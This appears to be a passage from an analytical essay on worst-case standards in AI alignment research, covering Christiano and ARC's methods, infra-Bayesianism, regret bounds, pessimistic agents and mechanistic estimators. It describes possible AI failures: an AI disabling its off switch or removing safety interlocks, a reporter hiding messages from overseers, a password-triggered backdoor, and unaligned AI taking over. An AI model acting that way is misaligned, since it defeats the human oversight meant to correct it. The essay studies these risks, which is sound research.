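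If Christiano's own 2021 guess at the expected loss from failing to align AI is right, an average-case standard already justifies a great deal of work on more robust methods.

But the Bayesian argument has problems when the stakes are extremely high. If X is a million, the developer should switch to the robust method once the probability of world 3 passes about 1 in 54,000. She can't determine from experiments on today's models whether the probability is above that threshold, and two sensible people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of 1,000. As X grows, the threshold approaches zero, and the Bayesian ends up letting a very unlikely event control the decision, which is what Harsanyi objected to. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule doesn't help, because the upper limit on the probability of world 3 would have to be just as tiny before she could use the tested method.

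In this situation, a Bayesian and someone applying the worst-case standard would reject many of the same algorithms, but only the Bayesian would credit researchers for making world 3 less likely without ruling it out.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor (a pseudonym) presented infra-Bayesianism, a general theory of how an agent should learn. The theory includes a rule like Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

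An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. As evidence comes in, the agent gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it well. This can go wrong if the true hypothesis isn't on the list. A real-world agent's list can't include the true hypothesis, because a complete description of the world would have to include the agent itself.

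An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of a hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0, which leaves the remaining bits completely open. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, like C in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The agent judges each course of action by the worst environment that fits the hypothesis, as if an enemy called Murphy had chosen it. This gives the agent a guaranteed minimum, and it will do better if nobody is really working against it.

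Such an agent could still cross the street. It assumes the worst within each hypothesis, but it assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses and can learn which ones hold. One hypothesis might put the chance of an accident at a quiet crossing below one in a million without specifying the colour of the next car. If experience supports this hypothesis, the agent can rely on it.

The agent can also still choose between options when it allows that anything could happen. Suppose it gives 95% probability to the original table and 5% to a hypothesis under which every option might lose 100. The hypothesis adds 5 to each option's expected loss, bringing the totals to 7.2, 24.1 and 43, so the order of the options stays the same. Under plain minimax, the same possibility would have made all three options equally bad.

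Infra-Bayesian agents also carry out their plans, because when they learn something, they keep track of what they would have received if they had learned something else. In the urn game, let b be the probability of black before the draw, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. After the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow, it compares

black: 100b + 100(2/3 − b) = 66.67

red: 33.33 + 100(2/3 − b), which is at least 33.33

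The term 100(2/3 − b) is what the agent would have won on average from yellow. Because the agent includes this term, it bets on black as it planned. Without a prize for yellow, the term would be zero and the agent would bet on red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compared this behaviour to worrying about lost money. Infra-Bayesianism therefore gives up one of Siniscalchi's three properties, as any such theory must.

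Researchers have since studied how quickly such agents can learn, for instance in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that these agents do better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the worst case, which is what they try to improve.

Infra-Bayesianism is about how an agent should act, so it applies only indirectly to judging an alignment algorithm. Researchers who followed its example would assume the worst about the parts of an AI they can't model and use whatever they have learned about the rest. This standard is more demanding than an average-case one but less demanding than the worst-case one, because researchers could rely on well-supported facts about how networks learn even if it's logically possible for them to be false.

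### Choosing research ideas and choosing systems

All these rules are for choosing what to do, whereas Christiano and ARC mainly use the worst-case standard to decide which ideas deserve more work. A wrong rejection does much less harm in research than in deployment. A company that refuses to deploy a system that would have been safe loses all the benefits the system could have provided, while a researcher who drops an idea that would have worked loses some of the time spent on it and can come back to it later.

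Someone who minimises expected loss can therefore use the worst-case standard for research without accepting minimax, as long as she believes it is a useful filter that takes little effort to apply. Suppose researchers have 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would work on real AI systems. The breaker finds counterexamples to 855 of the 900 bad ideas and 60 of the 100 good ones, leaving 45 bad ideas and 40 good ones. The researchers have discarded most of their good ideas, but an idea that survives has a 47% chance of working, up from 10%.

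The filter can't help a company that has to decide what to deploy when all its methods have failed. The company then needs a rule for comparing its options, and has to face the objections to whichever rule it picks.

The filter is useful to the extent that bad ideas fail it more often than good ones. The argument between Rawls and Harsanyi offers some guidance on this. Rawls warned that "objections by way of counterexamples are to be made with care", because we already know every theory is wrong somewhere, and what matters is which available theory is the best approximation. Harsanyi replied that a counterexample to a theory's basic principles is much more serious than one that affects a minor detail.

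The breaker's counterexamples differ in the same way. ARC's human simulator exposed a problem with the baseline's central idea, while the reporter that hides messages in facts about the far side of the Moon depends on a much more specific assumption. A researcher deciding what to work on next should take the human simulator more seriously.

The filter would be useless if the breaker could defeat almost everything. If 99% of the good ideas and 99% of the bad ones failed, about ten of the 1,000 would survive and only one of those would work, the same proportion as before the filter.

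## The objection that no method can pass

Christiano's critics suspect that the breaker really can defeat almost everything, and there is some simple mathematics behind their suspicion.

### A bad model for every set of examples

Let D be the finite set of examples that developers train on, and let f be a model that does what they want on every input. The breaker can describe a second model, g:

g(x) = f(x) if x is in D

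g(x) = the most harmful output available if x is not in D

The two models have the same training loss, so the loss gives no reason to expect f rather than g. Collecting more examples makes D larger, but it is still finite. Testing has the same limit, because the breaker can add the test inputs to D before defining g.

Developers could penalise complexity, which would count against a model that has to memorise every example. But the breaker can switch to a model that behaves like f until a certain date and does harm afterwards. This model's description is only slightly longer than f's, and if the model also fits a few mislabelled examples better, it may have the lower total score.

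The commenter whose failure story seemed to fit any algorithm argued that the problem also goes beyond training data. Even if developers completely controlled how an AI thinks, he said, they could never consider every circumstance it might meet. Only a proof that assumed nothing about those circumstances would solve this, and he thought getting one was nearly impossible.

He suggested that human thinking has the same weakness. People have to learn again when they enter a new field or a pandemic begins, and someone in a universe with different physics would die at once. People also disagree about unfamiliar choices. Some would press a button that put everyone in a state of artificial bliss forever, while others would be appalled by the idea.

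Steinhardt also expects most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning. He wrote his doctoral thesis about such assumptions and doesn't oppose them in general. In one paper he made a few statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about everything else, but the statistical assumptions were unrealistic and the method was too brittle to use. He also expected that nobody could make a language model fully robust to adversarial inputs with the techniques then available. He thought even a fairly restricted adversary would defeat a model that also had to stay accurate on ordinary tests.

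### Eight inputs and six labels

A small example shows where the impossibility comes from. Three switches control a light bulb in some unknown way. Each can be up or down, so there are eight settings. Someone tries six and finds that the bulb lights exactly when the first switch is up. The untried settings are up-up-down and down-up-up.

Each untried setting could leave the bulb lit or dark, so four worlds fit everything seen so far. The table compares the guesses of a person who expects the pattern to continue with those of a contrarian who expects it to reverse.

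| World | Up-up-down | Down-up-up | Correct guesses if you expect the pattern to continue | Correct guesses if you expect it to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lit | dark | 2 | 0 |
| B | lit | lit | 1 | 1 |
| C | dark | dark | 1 | 1 |
| D | dark | lit | 0 | 2 |

Any fixed pair of guesses is completely right in one of the four worlds, completely wrong in another, and half right in the other two. If one wrong guess counts as failure, every method of guessing fails in three of the four.

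More data doesn't change this unless it covers every input. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings. If you test a million of them, 48,576 remain untested, and 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ worlds fit the results.

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training data, if you average equally over every possible rule that links inputs to labels. In the table, both people average one correct guess out of two, so the contrarian does as well as the person who trusts the pattern.

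Wolpert's theorem treats every wrong label as equally bad and excludes inputs that were in the training data. It also depends on the equal weights, which few people would say describe the real world. With equal weights, a million successes in a row would give us no reason to expect another, and the chance that a pattern would hold for all 48,576 untried settings would be one in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶. Neural networks generalise far better than that. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that an alignment algorithm will *probably* fail.

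But the objection to the worst-case standard doesn't depend on the theorem. Under that standard, world D is enough to reject the person who trusts the pattern, whether D's probability is a quarter or one in a billion. Someone who thinks Wolpert's average is absurd still has to either explain why D doesn't count or change what they ask the method to do.

### Aiming for low regret

Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, so one commenter answered Steinhardt by changing the goal to low regret, which a method can guarantee.

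Suppose a learner has to make T decisions and can take advice from N experts, which may be people, models or fixed rules. In each round it follows one expert, then finds out how much each expert's advice would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary can choose the losses. If Lᵢ is expert i's total loss so far, the learner gives that expert the weight

wᵢ = e^(−ηLᵢ)

and picks an expert at random with probability proportional to weight. The number η sets how quickly it turns away from experts that do badly. This method is called exponential weights, and its expected total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most

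(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large if the learner reacts too slowly to the evidence, and the second is large if it reacts too fast. Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal, which gives the bound

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With 10,000 rounds and 100 experts, η is about 0.061 and each term is about 76, so the regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 a round. With a million rounds, the bound is about 0.0015 a round.

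This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch result, because regret compares the learner only with its own experts. Suppose the learner has to predict 10,000 coin tosses with two experts, one that always says heads and one that always says tails. The better expert could be wrong 5,000 times. The learner can then expect to be wrong at most about 5,059 times, which counts as low regret even though such predictions are useless.

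Low regret could still be valuable in alignment. Suppose in every world at least one of 100 methods works, but nobody knows which. No single method passes the worst-case standard, but a learner that tries them all will do nearly as well on average as a method that works.

But the learner has to see the true losses. In the SmartVault, a theft hidden by a perfect camera hack looks like a success to the owner, so she would record a loss of zero. The learner would then do nearly as well as the best expert at producing reassuring videos.

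### When one mistake is too many

Even with perfect feedback, a limit on total regret doesn't limit the damage from any one decision. A bound of 152 allows the learner to lose 1 more than the best expert in each of 152 rounds. If losses must stay between 0 and 1 and a catastrophe is a million times worse than an ordinary mistake, the mistake counts as 0.000001 and the catastrophe as 1, so the bound still allows 152 catastrophes.

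Christiano's post *low stakes alignment* therefore considers the case where a small number of bad decisions can't do much harm. When the inputs change, an AI may behave badly for a while, but developers can keep retraining it on the new data until it adapts. For example, an email filter might let through a few hundred messages of a new kind of scam before it improves, which would do little harm in total. He notes that gradient descent has a proven regret bound when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), but that people usually can't prove much of interest about neural networks.

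Guarding the vault is different because one theft is enough to lose the diamond, and training on later data won't bring it back. An AI could also fail by dismantling the process meant to correct its failures, which would prevent retraining.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and more or less rely on trying everything. They propose instead to define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

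Multiplying is much less forgiving than adding. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each round is 15 times smaller than the average regret that exponential weights allows over 10,000 rounds. But the chance of getting through all 10,000 is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0045%

or about one in 22,000.

Irreversible choices can also make low regret impossible. Suppose an agent must go through one of two identical doors, which lock behind it. Behind one door it loses nothing, and behind the other it loses 1 every round. An agent that picks the left door has a regret of 10,000 after 10,000 rounds if the right door was the safe one. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is 5,000 whichever door is safe, and the average per round stays at 0.5 however many rounds follow. Exponential weights avoids this problem only because its setting lets the learner switch experts every round.

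### Saying "I don't know"

A learner can avoid all mistakes, even in the worst case, by refusing to guess. In the switch example, it could say "I don't know" unless every world that fits the data gives the same answer. It would then answer correctly for the six settings it had seen and decline to answer for the other two.

But the learner would also learn nothing beyond what it had already seen. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. A learner trained on a billion of them would give no answer unless it was shown one of those exact images again, so no developer would consider it competitive.

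The learner can answer more questions if it is allowed to assume more. If it assumes that only one of the three switches matters, it can conclude from the six results that the first switch is the one that matters, and then work out the other two answers. But that assumption rules out worlds B, C and D, so the learner will make mistakes if one of them is real.

A system can ask someone instead of staying silent. Plaut and colleagues allow their agent a limited number of questions to a mentor. They first prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also assume that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar inputs. World D would violate this assumption if we counted the untried settings as similar to the tried ones.

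### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that asks for help less and less often and still probably avoids disaster. It learns by trial and error from rewards between 0 and 1. It starts with a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in.

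At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then prefers the plan whose worst result across these models is best. Suppose it gives three models probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. A familiar plan would earn 0.6 in all three, while a new plan would earn 0.9, 0.7 and 0, respectively. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and prefers the new plan. If β is 0.99, it considers all three and prefers the familiar plan.

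The agent can also let a mentor, perhaps a person, choose the next action. It does this when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, and whenever even its best plan would get no reward in the worst case. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened, such as an AI disabling its own off switch. Imagine a model exactly like the real world except that all rewards stop forever once E happens, and let w_E be the probability that the agent gives this model at the start. Cohen and Hutter prove that

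P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

The proof works because the false model and the true one make identical predictions until E happens, so no earlier evidence can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the false model stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that would immediately cause E then earns nothing in the worst case, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

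If w_E is one in a million, β has to be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee a 99% chance of safety. Developers can ease this requirement by letting the mentor act alone at first, which gives the agent time to become more confident in the true model.

The theorem is attractive because the designers don't have to describe E or be able to recognise it. The SmartVault's owner might approve a complicated plan without seeing that it ends in a theft, but she would never come up with such a plan herself. Cohen and Hutter make the same point about mentors in general. It may be safer to have people show an AI what to do than to have them judge what it proposes.

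### What the pessimistic agent assumes and costs

The theorem requires that the agent's list of models include the real world, and that a similar list include the mentor's way of choosing. The rewards the agent receives must never fall below some positive minimum. A computer must also be able to check, within set limits on time and memory, whether E has happened. These conditions are fairly mild, because the lists can be infinite and the designers can set generous limits. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent is *probably* safe, so it fails a literal reading of the worst-case standard.

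The mentor also has to be trustworthy in unfamiliar situations, as one of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows. A mentor repeatedly chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although the reward is 1 for heads and only 0.5 for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure the choices aren't those of a fair coin. If the mentor made all the choices, E would probably never happen. With the agent involved, E is certain to happen eventually, however close β is to 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows the mentor to take the final step. But it means an agent can lead its mentor towards an event that the mentor alone would probably never have caused.

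The method makes the agent far less competitive. Cohen and Hutter say nobody could run the agent unless its list of models were very simple, though they hope for practical approximations. They prove that the agent will eventually match the mentor but can't say how long that will take. They also cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Even with unlimited computing power, the agent would have trouble with anything new. The first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as the first disabled off switch. If the two events have similar values of w_E, an agent pessimistic enough to avoid disabling the switch will also avoid producing the cure, unless the mentor takes the step that brings the cure about. The agent can do better than its mentor at familiar tasks, as it does with the coin. But developers want powerful AI largely for things people haven't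 managed to do, and a developer who left out the pessimism would have a system free to try them.

### How much the standard asks for

Christiano himself answers that he asks only for an AI that isn't egregiously misaligned, not for correct predictions. The commenter who defended low regret hoped that "having your robot not deliberately murder you" might also be a sensible goal in the worst case, though he said it remained to be seen whether it was feasible.

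Christiano originally called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange way to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *My research methodology* that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything. He worried that a newcomer would think a treacherous AI required special code, when the danger comes from simply training a giant model to get high ratings.

Christiano changed the wording and answered with his comparison to a compressed file that makes a computer record your keystrokes. His main point was that very few failures differ so clearly from what you want that you can hope to avoid them in the worst case. He added that this clear difference doesn't make them easy to avoid.

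Yudkowsky had already argued that comparisons with software have a weakness, because nobody can yet show in detail what the safe code would look like in AI. Programmers can do this for a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than it has room for, which can let an attacker take control of the computer. Careless programmers often make this mistake, but others know how to write code that checks the length of the data first.

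Another commenter doubted that calling the failure preventable meant very much. The commenter compared it to strapping rockets to an armchair to fly up to your roof and dying in a fireball, which you could also have prevented by staying on the ground. Christiano replied that he meant something stronger, that people could run the AI and still prevent the failure. He thought this didn't depend on how the experimental facts turned out. The commenter then asked whether he meant that in every possible world where people like us build a very capable AI and it becomes egregiously misaligned, they could have built it in a way that avoided this.

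That is roughly what Christiano needs, and he has an intuition for it but no proof. Under the no-free-lunch argument, avoiding catastrophe does look much easier than being correct. Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible actions for each input, of which one is correct and one is catastrophic. For two untried inputs, only one in a million of the possible models gets both right, while 99.8% avoid catastrophe on both.

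The advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows. With 48,576 untried inputs, the share of models that never choose a catastrophic action is

0.999⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²²

or less than one in a billion trillion. This isn't the probability that training would produce a safe model, because training doesn't pick models at random. But examples alone can't guarantee that an AI will avoid even one terrible action. For the worst-case standard, one catastrophic model that fits the data would be enough anyway.

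The program that opens compressed files doesn't rely on examples. Programmers can run it without access to the network or the keyboard, since it needs neither to do its job, and then it can't steal keystrokes whatever the file contains. An AI that manages a company's computers does need network access. The more useful an AI is, the more harm it can usually do with the powers its job requires, so developers can't get the same guarantee just by taking those powers away.

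I think Christiano is right that avoiding egregious misalignment demands much less than predicting correctly, and that no-free-lunch theorems don't show it is impossible. But a demand can be small without anyone knowing how to meet it. People already know how to build the safeguard for the compressed file, and Yudkowsky's complaint is that AI has no such safeguard yet.

Christiano has allowed that the problem may be extremely hard. He compares it to P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Decades of work haven't settled that question, but researchers have learned a good deal about why it is so difficult, and he thinks even that much progress on alignment would be worth having.

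### What the objection establishes

No competitive method that relies on generalisation alone can meet an unrestricted worst-case standard. Such a method evaluates models only by what they do on a finite set of inputs, so it can't exclude the harmful model g. Because the method is competitive, the AI will have to act on inputs unlike those it has seen, with enough power to do serious damage. Because the standard is unrestricted, the breaker can use the world in which training produces g.

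A method that also uses the model's internals may do better. A network's weights determine its output on every input, including those nobody has tried, so f and g must have different weights even though they behave identically on D. ARC's penalties on the human simulator were attempts to use such differences. Nobody has shown that this kind of method can work in every case, but the argument from finite data doesn't rule it out.

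The developers could instead refuse to count g, arguing that gradient descent would never produce it. Almost everyone who trusts a trained model already makes a similar assumption, usually without stating it. Defenders of the worst-case standard have to state their assumption, and it has to exclude g without excluding the failures they are worried about.

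## Restricting which worlds count

Christiano adds an assumption only when every algorithm he can think of looks doomed. He then goes back to the failure stories and may adopt an assumption that rules out some of them and that he thinks makes alignment possible. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Suppose an alignment algorithm works perfectly and produces an AI that is honest and accepts correction. The breaker can still tell a story in which someone else builds an unaligned AI that gradually takes over because it can do things that people with aligned AI can't or won't do. Making the first AI more honest would not prevent this.

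*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) defines the assumption that excludes such stories. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that would win them a similar amount of influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to use it for.

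If people with aligned AI start with 99% of the world's resources, they can copy whatever the unaligned AI does and expect to keep about 99%. A one-time advantage for the unaligned AI makes little difference. If it doubled its resources once, its share would rise from 1% to about 2%. But if its resources doubled every year while everyone else's doubled every two years, it would overtake them in just over 13 years. The assumption rules out lasting advantages of this kind.

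Christiano listed many ways the assumption could be false. For instance, an unaligned AI might threaten to kill people, a strategy that is hard to copy for anyone who wants them to live. In the comments, he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Another commenter later called the assumption "more-or-less totally false", partly because people would be too busy arguing among themselves to carry out a good plan.

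Wei Dai thought "assumption" was the wrong word, because Christiano seemed to be proposing that people work to make it true. Christiano replied that he had meant something to assume for the sake of argument, so that he could say a particular AI would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held. He agreed that the goal of making it true needed a better name.

Used this way, the assumption lets someone designing a training method ignore scenarios involving outside competitors while other people try to make sure that competitors have no lasting advantage. The designer still doesn't know that the outcome will be good, and a developer who deploys the AI before anyone has dealt with the competitors is only hoping that the assumption holds.

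An assumption can also hide part of the problem. Dai pointed out that an AI that defers to its user will also go along with the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the user could ask for flexible influence and leave the strategy to the AI. Dai suspected that Christiano had narrow requests in mind when he argued that such an AI was safe, but broad ones when he argued that it was competitive. Christiano said the narrow requests were for intermediate steps in training, and that the finished AI would follow what its user would want after reflection.

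### When an assumption only rescues a method

Any algorithm can pass the worst-case standard if its supporters choose the right assumption. For an algorithm A, they can keep only the worlds in

W′ = {w in W : L(A, w) < τ}

which are the worlds where A works. "Training never produces a human simulator" would rescue ARC's baseline in exactly this way. An assumption therefore needs support that doesn't come from the method it saves. The cryptographers' limit on an attacker's computing power has such support, because it applies to every scheme and people keep testing it by trying to factor large numbers.

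One commenter on Christiano's 2021 post complained that alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions. He blamed a habit from machine learning, where people usually assume nothing about the function a model has to learn. For an AI that acts in the world, this means assuming nothing about its surroundings, not even that a powerful organisation is overseeing it.

His own design has three safety interlocks, which limit an AI's capabilities in specific ways to make it easier to control. He admitted that a breaker can always describe an unlikely failure. In one, an AI that runs a paperclip factory considers removing the interlocks from its own computer. It wrongly predicts that the computer will stay untouched and that the factory will make more paperclips than under any other plan. The commenter assumes that this error is very unlikely, and he would support that assumption with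 simulations and experiments. He asked Christiano whether it was a valid assumption to add.

The worst-case standard shouldn't allow this assumption, because it just says that this particular design rarely fails. It may be sensible to test that claim and accept a small remaining risk, but people should call that a quantile standard. The strategy-stealing assumption is fairer, because it doesn't mention any training method and so can't favour one over another that is equally competitive, but it isn't better supported.

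Each new assumption also weakens the guarantee. If an algorithm works in every world where its assumptions hold, the chance that it fails is at most the chance that one of them is false. Five independent assumptions that are each 95% likely all hold with a probability of

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

so nothing protects the developers in the other 23%.

### Assuming the worst about one part of the problem

Researchers can also assume the worst about one part of a problem and use ordinary statistics for the rest. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) wanted to measure how often a model makes mistakes on new, unlabeled data. This is impossible without any assumptions, because the correct labels could be anything.

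They assume that each input has three parts that are independent once you know the correct label, and that the model's loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each part. Suppose a hospital diagnoses a disease from a scan, a blood test and the patient's own description. Among patients who have the disease, and among those who don't, a misleading scan must not make a misleading blood test more likely.

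They restrict almost nothing else. The new patients can be very different from those in the training data, and the best way to diagnose them may have changed. The probabilities don't have to follow any standard formula.

A simplified case shows how this can be enough. Suppose three programs each look at one part and answer "yes" or "no", and each is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is correct. Let a₁ be the accuracy of program 1, and let D₁₂ be how often programs 1 and 2 agree minus how often they disagree. Independence implies that D₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), and likewise for the other pairs, so

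(2a₁ − 1)² = D₁₂ × D₁₃ / D₂₃

If programs 1 and 2 agree on 74% of patients, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The right-hand side is then 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and program 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for program 2 and 70% for program 3, without using the correct diagnosis for any patient.

But −0.8 also squares to 0.64, so the accuracies could instead be 10%, 20% and 30%. If "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings, the programs would agree just as often. Steinhardt and Liang's theorem has the same limitation, so they need some other reason to believe that the model matches each label to the right cases.

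The theorem guarantees, with high probability, an estimate within any chosen error ε. The number of unlabelled examples needed grows as 1/ε² and with the number of possible labels, but it doesn't depend on the size of the inputs or the number of weights in the model. It also rises when one label is rare. If only one video in a million shows a theft, the SmartVault's owner would have to wait for about a million videos to see one.

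The guarantee disappears if the three parts can go wrong together. Suppose three programs each watch a different camera in the SmartVault, and in 10% of the videos a thief fools all three with the same hack. The programs are right in all the other videos, so they always agree, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% when the true accuracy is 90%.

Steinhardt and Liang had noticed a milder version of this. For example, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, so errors in different parts of an image are linked. Steinhardt and Liang showed that the parts can sometimes be independent only within each way of writing it. Even so, Steinhardt later called this method too brittle in practice. In the comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, he added that this kind of work is generally much harder than using the data you have, and that there are many choices about which part to treat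 as the worst case.

This brittleness comes from the part that the researchers did not treat as the worst case. They should therefore use ordinary statistics only for things that have no reason to go wrong together, which is roughly how ARC has ended up dividing its problem.

### Explaining behaviour without a proof

ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in its 2021 report. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, much of its later work is about heuristic explanations. These are arguments for why a model behaves as it does. They should be precise enough for a computer to use but don't have to be proofs.

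Mathematicians use arguments like this about twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. There are 78,498 primes below a million, or about 7.85% of the numbers. If being prime were independent for n and n + 2, we would expect

1,000,000 × 0.0785² ≈ 6,160

pairs. The real number is 8,169. The estimate is too low because the two events aren't independent. If n is odd, for instance, n + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Allowing for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, which gives roughly 8,130. Neither argument proves anything, but when the first one failed, there was a reason for the failure and a better argument that took it into account.

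ARC wants a computer to find explanations like this for a neural network while the network is training. People wouldn't be able to read them, but other programs could use them to predict what the network will do.

For this to work in the worst case, every behaviour a network could have must have an explanation. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, a reversible circuit turns each possible input into a different output. With five wires, there are 32 possible inputs and 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to rearrange them. If a small circuit that looks random leaves all 32 inputs unchanged, we should expect a reason other than luck. Perhaps the second half of the circuit undoes the first. ARC hopes that such explanations are never much longer than a description of the behaviour itself.

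Like strategy stealing, the principle is an added assumption, but it is about mathematics rather than society. It rules out worlds in which a network is dangerous for no reason that anyone could state. It doesn't mention any alignment method, and a single clear counterexample would refute it.

### Estimating very small probabilities

One use for such explanations is low-probability estimation, or working out how often a model will do something too rare to show up in tests. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a test of a million random inputs has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A company whose model answers a billion questions a day should expect it to happen about once a day.

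ARC tried this on small language models. A method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than sampling inputs, but no better than red-teaming (searching for inputs that cause the rare behaviour). So far, ARC has not shown a practical advantage over red-teaming.

ARC points out that red-teaming still fails in some theoretical cases. A model might misbehave only when it receives a certain 40-letter password, and store that password in scrambled form, as websites do. Searching for the password would be hopeless, but someone who found the check among the model's calculations could work out that a random string of 40 letters passes it about once in 4 × 10⁵⁶ tries. Real inputs could pass much more often if another AI knows the password, so the estimate also depends on a good description of the inputs.

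### Counting prime factors

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), whose author says he isn't speaking for the whole organisation, explains how the work has changed since then. ARC now looks for mechanistic estimators, procedures that estimate a model's behaviour from its weights without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of the model, so if two neurons are active together on 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume they will be on the next one. ARC admits it doesn't have a clear definition of "mechanistic".

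Its main example is about whole numbers. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, λ(12) = −1. The problem is to estimate the average of λ over all the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about 1.07 billion:

S = (1/2³⁰) Σ λ(i)

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers at random and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 an odd number. The values of λ that we have seen add up to 40. There are two ways to turn this into an estimate of S:

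sampling: 40/1,000 = 0.04

mechanistic: 40/2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

The sampling estimate assumes that the numbers we haven't checked are like the ones we have, so it implies that 52% of all numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. The mechanistic estimate presumes that λ is +1 half the time and that its values for different numbers are independent. Each number we check then changes only its own term in the sum, so our estimate stays very close to 50%.

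If those presumptions are right, the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate. Its typical error is about √(2³⁰)/2³⁰, or 0.00003, compared with about 0.03 for sampling 1,000 numbers. Both methods need the same amount of checking, and the improvement comes entirely from the presumptions.

Patterns in λ can be misleading. In 1919 George Pólya noticed that, for every limit above 1 he had checked, the numbers from 1 up to that limit included at least as many with an odd number of prime factors as with an even number. The pattern first fails at 906,150,257, which is below 2³⁰. Until then, someone relying on past cases would have had good reason to expect it to continue.

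ARC accepts that an estimator of this kind "could have terrible performance". Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to zero in the long run, but not that it has the kind of independence the estimator relies on. That independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproven. If λ were +1 for nearly every number, the mechanistic estimate would still be close to 50% after 1,000 checks, while sampling would reveal the pattern at once. ARC answers that there would be a reason for such a pattern, which someone could give to the estimator as advice. Without the no-coincidence principle, ARC would have no grounds for expecting such advice to exist.

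### The Matching Sampling Principle

The Matching Sampling Principle extends this idea to neural networks. It is the claim that, for any network architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator performs at least as well as sampling on random networks with that architecture.

ARC has an estimator for the multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which each layer of artificial neurons feeds the next. It starts with inputs from a known bell-shaped distribution and calculates the average and spread of the first layer's values, along with finer statistics called cumulants. It uses these to calculate the same statistics for the second layer, and so on to the output. On average over random weights, it needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

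This is an average-case result. A network with random weights doesn't do anything useful, and training moves the weights a long way from random. In 2021, ARC wanted methods that worked on any logically and physically possible model. The Matching Sampling Principle allows an estimator to fail badly on some networks as long as it does well on average, and the networks people want to use could easily be among those.

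ARC hopes to close this gap by describing an unusual network as a typical example of something else. Suppose a string of 1,000 ones and zeros contains 900 ones. That is about 25 standard deviations above the 500 we would expect from a fair coin, but it is typical of a coin that lands on "one" 90% of the time. The advice "this coin is biased, 90 to 10" is very short, yet it makes the string unsurprising and lets us compress it from 1,000 bits to about 470.

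A trained network would need far more advice than a coin. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned to play board games without examples of human play. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce the whole network, but running it means repeating the training. ARC guesses that the right advice may be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

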